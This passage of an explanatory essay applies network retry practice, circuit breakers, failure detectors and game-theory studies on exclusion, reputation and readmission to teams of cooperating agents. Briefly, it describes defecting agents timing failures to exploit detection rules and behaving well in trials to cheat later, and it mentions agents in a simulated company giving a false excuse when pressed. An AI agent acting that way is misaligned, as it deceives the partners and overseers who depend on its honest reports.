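Programs that call other services over a network also must decide when to retry. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends exponential backoff, in which the wait grows by a constant factor after each failure, usually up to a maximum. If the first wait is one minute and each later wait is twice as long, ten attempts cover about eight and a half hours. Ten attempts a minute apart cover only nine minutes and could all fail because of the same short fault. Amazon also limits the number of attempts in almost all cases.

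Too many retries can prevent recovery. Amazon's guide calls retries "selfish" because a program that retries takes more of the service's time to improve its own chances. If a request passes through five layers of software and each layer tries three times, a failing database at the bottom may receive 3⁵ = 243 times its usual load. A similar effect may explain why, in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, two of the models completed far fewer tasks when software repeated its requests every round.

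Whether to retry also depends on the type of error. Software from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, automatically retries only errors that are plausibly temporary, such as a dropped connection. If the service rejects a request because the request is faulty, resending it unchanged will usually fail for the same reason, so the program has to correct it first. Similarly, an agent whose offer was refused should change the offer before approaching the same agent again.

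A program can also stop calling a failing service and test it occasionally. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a method with three states.

- *Closed*: requests go through, and the program counts recent failures. The count resets regularly, so occasional failures don't add up.
- *Open*: after too many failures within a set period, the program blocks all requests for a while.
- *Half-open*: the program lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, normal service resumes. If any of them fails, the program blocks requests again, perhaps for longer.

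Amazon's engineers are less enthusiastic about this method because its sudden changes between states are hard to test and can delay recovery. They prefer to give each program a limited number of retries and, once those are used up, let it retry only at a fixed slow rate. Microsoft's guide also warns against using one circuit breaker for several independent providers, since a fault in one can then block requests to the others. A team would make the same mistake if it stopped dealing with every agent from a company because one of them failed.

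### What carries over to agents with motives

Growing intervals suit partners that are unable to cooperate, because a missing permission or an overloaded schedule may take an unknown time to fix. Trial requests also work well for them. But a defector, unlike a faulty machine, may plan its failures around the method that others use to detect them.

A defector could always answer just after the deadline. Under Chandra and Toueg's method, each late answer would lengthen the next waiting period, so the defector could delay a little longer every time. The waiting agent can prevent this by capping the waiting period, or by extending the deadline only when it can confirm the reason for the delay. A heartbeat is also weaker evidence about a defector, because it shows that an agent is active, not that it is willing to cooperate.

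Trial requests have a similar weakness. A repaired machine passes a trial, but so may a defector that plans to cheat later. If the defector could gain 2 by cheating in the trial and 20 by cheating after its return, it will behave well in the trial. Raising the stakes in small steps makes this strategy less attractive, because the defector must cooperate for longer before it can gain much.

A partner that knows the stopping rule can also exploit it. If an agent always makes six offers, each better than the last, a refuser that would have accepted the first has a reason to wait for the sixth. The agent can avoid this by making its best reasonable offer early and improving it only if it learns something new about the partner's objection.

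### Leaving a partner

An agent that stops trying to restore cooperation has to decide whether to keep dealing with the partner. In models of conditional dissociation, players can leave after a disappointing round. *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021) applies this to groups that share a common pot. If any member leaves, the group dissolves and everyone returns to a pool to find new partners. Leaving therefore protects a cooperator from a defector but also separates it from the other cooperators, whereas expelling only the defector would keep them together.

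The option to leave can support cooperation, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate defectors. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) reports that earlier work on pairs found that defectors can coexist with players who leave after a defection. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, find that the option helps when the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who could get 4 alone would have no reason to cooperate with anyone. A player who would get −1 alone would rather be exploited than leave, so its threat to leave would not be believable.

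Leaving deters defection only if the defector has trouble finding its next victim. A defector that finds a new cooperator every round gets 5 each time, more than the 3 it could get by cooperating. If it has to spend a round without a partner after each defection, and gets nothing for that round, it averages 2.5 and would do better to cooperate. Shared records make the search longer, because agents that have never met the defector can refuse it too.

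### How early errors become permanent

A record based on few dealings can be badly misleading, and refusing a partner prevents the record from improving. *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation* (Cetin and Bingol, 2018) simulates 100 agents that refuse any partner who has defected in half or more of their rounds together. Each agent defects at random at its own fixed rate, and each pair has about 30 chances to play per generation.

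An agent that means to cooperate may still defect by mistake one time in ten. If its first mistake comes in the first round, its record with that partner shows 100 per cent defection; if it comes in the second, the record shows 50 per cent. In both cases the partner refuses to play again, so the agent never gets to show its usual behaviour. Over a long series of rounds, the chance that a given partner refuses it is 20 per cent, and 19 of those 20 percentage points come from the first two rounds. If both members of a pair make mistakes at this rate, either may refuse the other, and 36 per cent of such pairs stop dealing for good.

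Waiting for more evidence solves most of the problem. If the partner applies the rule only after five rounds, the chance that it ever refuses this agent falls from 20 to about 2 per cent. But a constant defector can then exploit the partner five times instead of once.

In the simulations with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents with a better memory for past partners did worse, and memory shrank over the generations. Cooperators with good memories refused to play with other cooperators because of early mistakes. Defectors with good memories refused to play with each other, so they missed the 1 point each would have earned from mutual defection. Once memory had nearly disappeared, defectors took over.

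Memory was more useful when meeting a defector did real damage. In one run, an exploited player got −7 and mutual defectors got −6 each. At first, agents with good memories isolated the defectors, and cooperators filled the population. Memory then became a disadvantage because it mainly caused cooperators to refuse one another, so memories shrank and defectors returned. This cycle repeated until too few cautious cooperators were left to resist them. Quick exclusion is therefore easier to justify when one more bad encounter would do serious harm than when it would only waste a round.

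### Does it help to reduce dealings instead?

An agent could deal less with a disappointing partner instead of cutting it off, but early bad luck would still distort its judgement. Denrell (2024) shows this with a simple example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose dealings with a partner bring 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After two dealings, the agent has ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. It then averages all the results.

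If the first two dealings average 1, the expected average after ten more is 1/6, close to the true value. If they average −1, the expected average after one more is still −2/3. Good first impressions therefore get corrected much more than bad ones. Over all possible starts, the agent's final estimate averages −0.14 and is below zero 59 per cent of the time.

Under Denrell's formula, the average error is −0.24 if the agent excludes a partner after a bad start and −0.03 if it has five more dealings with that partner. A little continued contact therefore corrects much of the mistake. Using Bayes' rule instead of a simple average removes the average error, but when results and partners are both normally distributed, more than half of observers still end up with an estimate below the average for all partners.

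People seem to underestimate strangers for a similar reason. They find out when they trust a cheat, but usually not when they distrust an honest person. In one version of the trust game, a player can keep $10 or send it to a stranger, who receives $40 and may split it equally or keep it all. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues report in *Trust as a personal resource* that about 75 per cent of people in such games prove trustworthy, while participants' estimates are 20 to 30 per cent too low.

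In one experiment, participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one. According to one account, participants did not underestimate strangers' trustworthiness when they always learned how each stranger had behaved, but did when they learned this only after trusting. *Why So Cynical?* more cautiously reports that full feedback reduced cynicism. An agent that has stopped dealing with a partner can still get some feedback by checking how the partner treats others. This is less risky than a new trial, though the partner may treat others differently.

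### Trying again after a long conflict

The length of a conflict can also be a reason to try again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) model two groups whose members sometimes mistake a good action for a bad one. A single error can start a long conflict, as in the feuds between tit-for-tat players, but the current members know little about how it began. They eventually conclude that it probably started by mistake and try a good action, which begins the cycle again.

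A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the other group is well-meaning. If it isn't, conflict is certain. If it is, each round brings a 5 per cent chance of a misperception that starts a lasting conflict. By round 10, only 40 per cent of well-meaning groups would be in conflict, so a conflict at that point lowers the probability that the other group is well-meaning to 38 per cent. By round 50, 92 per cent of well-meaning groups would be in conflict, so a conflict then lowers the probability only to 58 per cent.

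This is compatible with the stopping rule, under which failures make recovery less likely, because that rule relies on failed attempts that test the partner. A conflict can continue without either side making such an attempt. The calculation also assumes that the groups don't know how the conflict started. Two agents with a complete log of their dealings could look up the first failure.

### Readmission and erased records

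The length of a temporary exclusion affects how an agent behaves after it returns. *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) reports an experiment in which groups could exclude members, who later returned. Groups excluded the least cooperative members and punished repeated defection more severely. Longer exclusion made people more cooperative after their return, but only when the group had not chosen its length. When members chose the length by vote, a quicker return limited retaliation, according to an earlier version of the paper (Solda and Villeval, 2018). People's behaviour after their return also depended on what they thought the others had intended. A team could therefore set the length of exclusion in advance, so that a returning agent is less likely to see it as a personal attack.

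A team could also erase old records, but agents that expect this have less reason to cooperate. Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework*, study a model in which each player meets two partners, one after the other. A player who defects against a cooperator gets a public mark, and honest players refuse to cooperate with anyone who has one. In this model, randomly erasing some of the marks never increases cooperation.

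Suppose exploiting a cooperator brings 1.5, and a player with a clean record has an 80 per cent chance that the next partner will cooperate. Erasing half of the marks adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.6 to a player's expected gain from exploiting an honest partner. It adds nothing for a player who cooperates, because that player has no mark to erase.

But in this model, every mark is deserved and no defector reforms. Mistakes and reform are the main reasons for erasing records, so the model measures the harm from erasing them but not the possible benefits. Suppose a team gains 10 by readmitting an agent it excluded by mistake, and loses 8 by readmitting a defector before excluding it again. Readmitting everyone then produces a net gain only if more than 44 per cent of the exclusions were mistakes. The loss of deterrence would raise that threshold.

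Correcting a record when there is evidence of a mistake is safer than erasing records at random. Chandra and Toueg propose a similar requirement, called repentance, for failure detectors. If a process gets proof that a suspect had not crashed, its detector must remove the suspect from its list of suspects. A defector can't count on such a correction unless it can fake the proof.

| Policy | Effect on a partner with a misleading early record | Effect on a defector |
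|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | It never gets a chance to correct the record. | It can't exploit the agent again. |
| Reduced dealings | The record improves slowly. | It can still exploit the agent on a small scale. |
| Periodic retrial | It can return once it passes a trial. | It may behave well until the stakes rise. |
| Random erasure | It may get a fresh start. | It may get one too, and can plan for it. |
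| Correction on evidence | It can return if it can show the mistake. | It stays out unless it can fake the evidence. |

For most failures, dealing with the partner less and occasionally giving it another trial seems better than excluding it permanently, because this limits losses and still lets the agent discover if it misjudged the partner. Permanent exclusion makes more sense if a single further defection could do irreparable harm. If a partner can't do a task, the team can give that task to someone else and keep the partner for work it does well.

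### When to accept a refusal

After some refusals, the team should stop trying at once. If the team would gain 20 from an agent's participation and the agent would lose 25, no payment could leave both better off. The team may not know the agent's loss, but if the agent rejects a payment close to the team's whole gain, that is strong evidence that no deal is possible.

The team should also take a refusal as final when the agent understands the terms, has a real choice and has given a clear answer. Asking again is reasonable if the terms or circumstances have changed, or if the first request was confusing. Otherwise, another request mainly adds pressure and may produce a false excuse, as it did in the simulated company where agents were protecting an employee from harassment.

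The stopping rule leaves out the burden that repeated requests place on the partner who refuses them. In the main example, suppose the partner and the agent each lose 1 per attempt. Counting both losses reduces the number of worthwhile attempts from six to four. An agent that considers only its own losses will keep asking too long, for the same reason that Amazon's engineers call retries selfish.

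The team can accept a teammate's refusal without giving that teammate the benefits of membership. It can share its files only with those who share theirs, as long as it doesn't withhold unrelated cooperation as a punishment. If nobody else has the missing file, the team may have to write the report without it. The team can still tell the teammate that the offer remains open, and let the teammate decide whether to respond.
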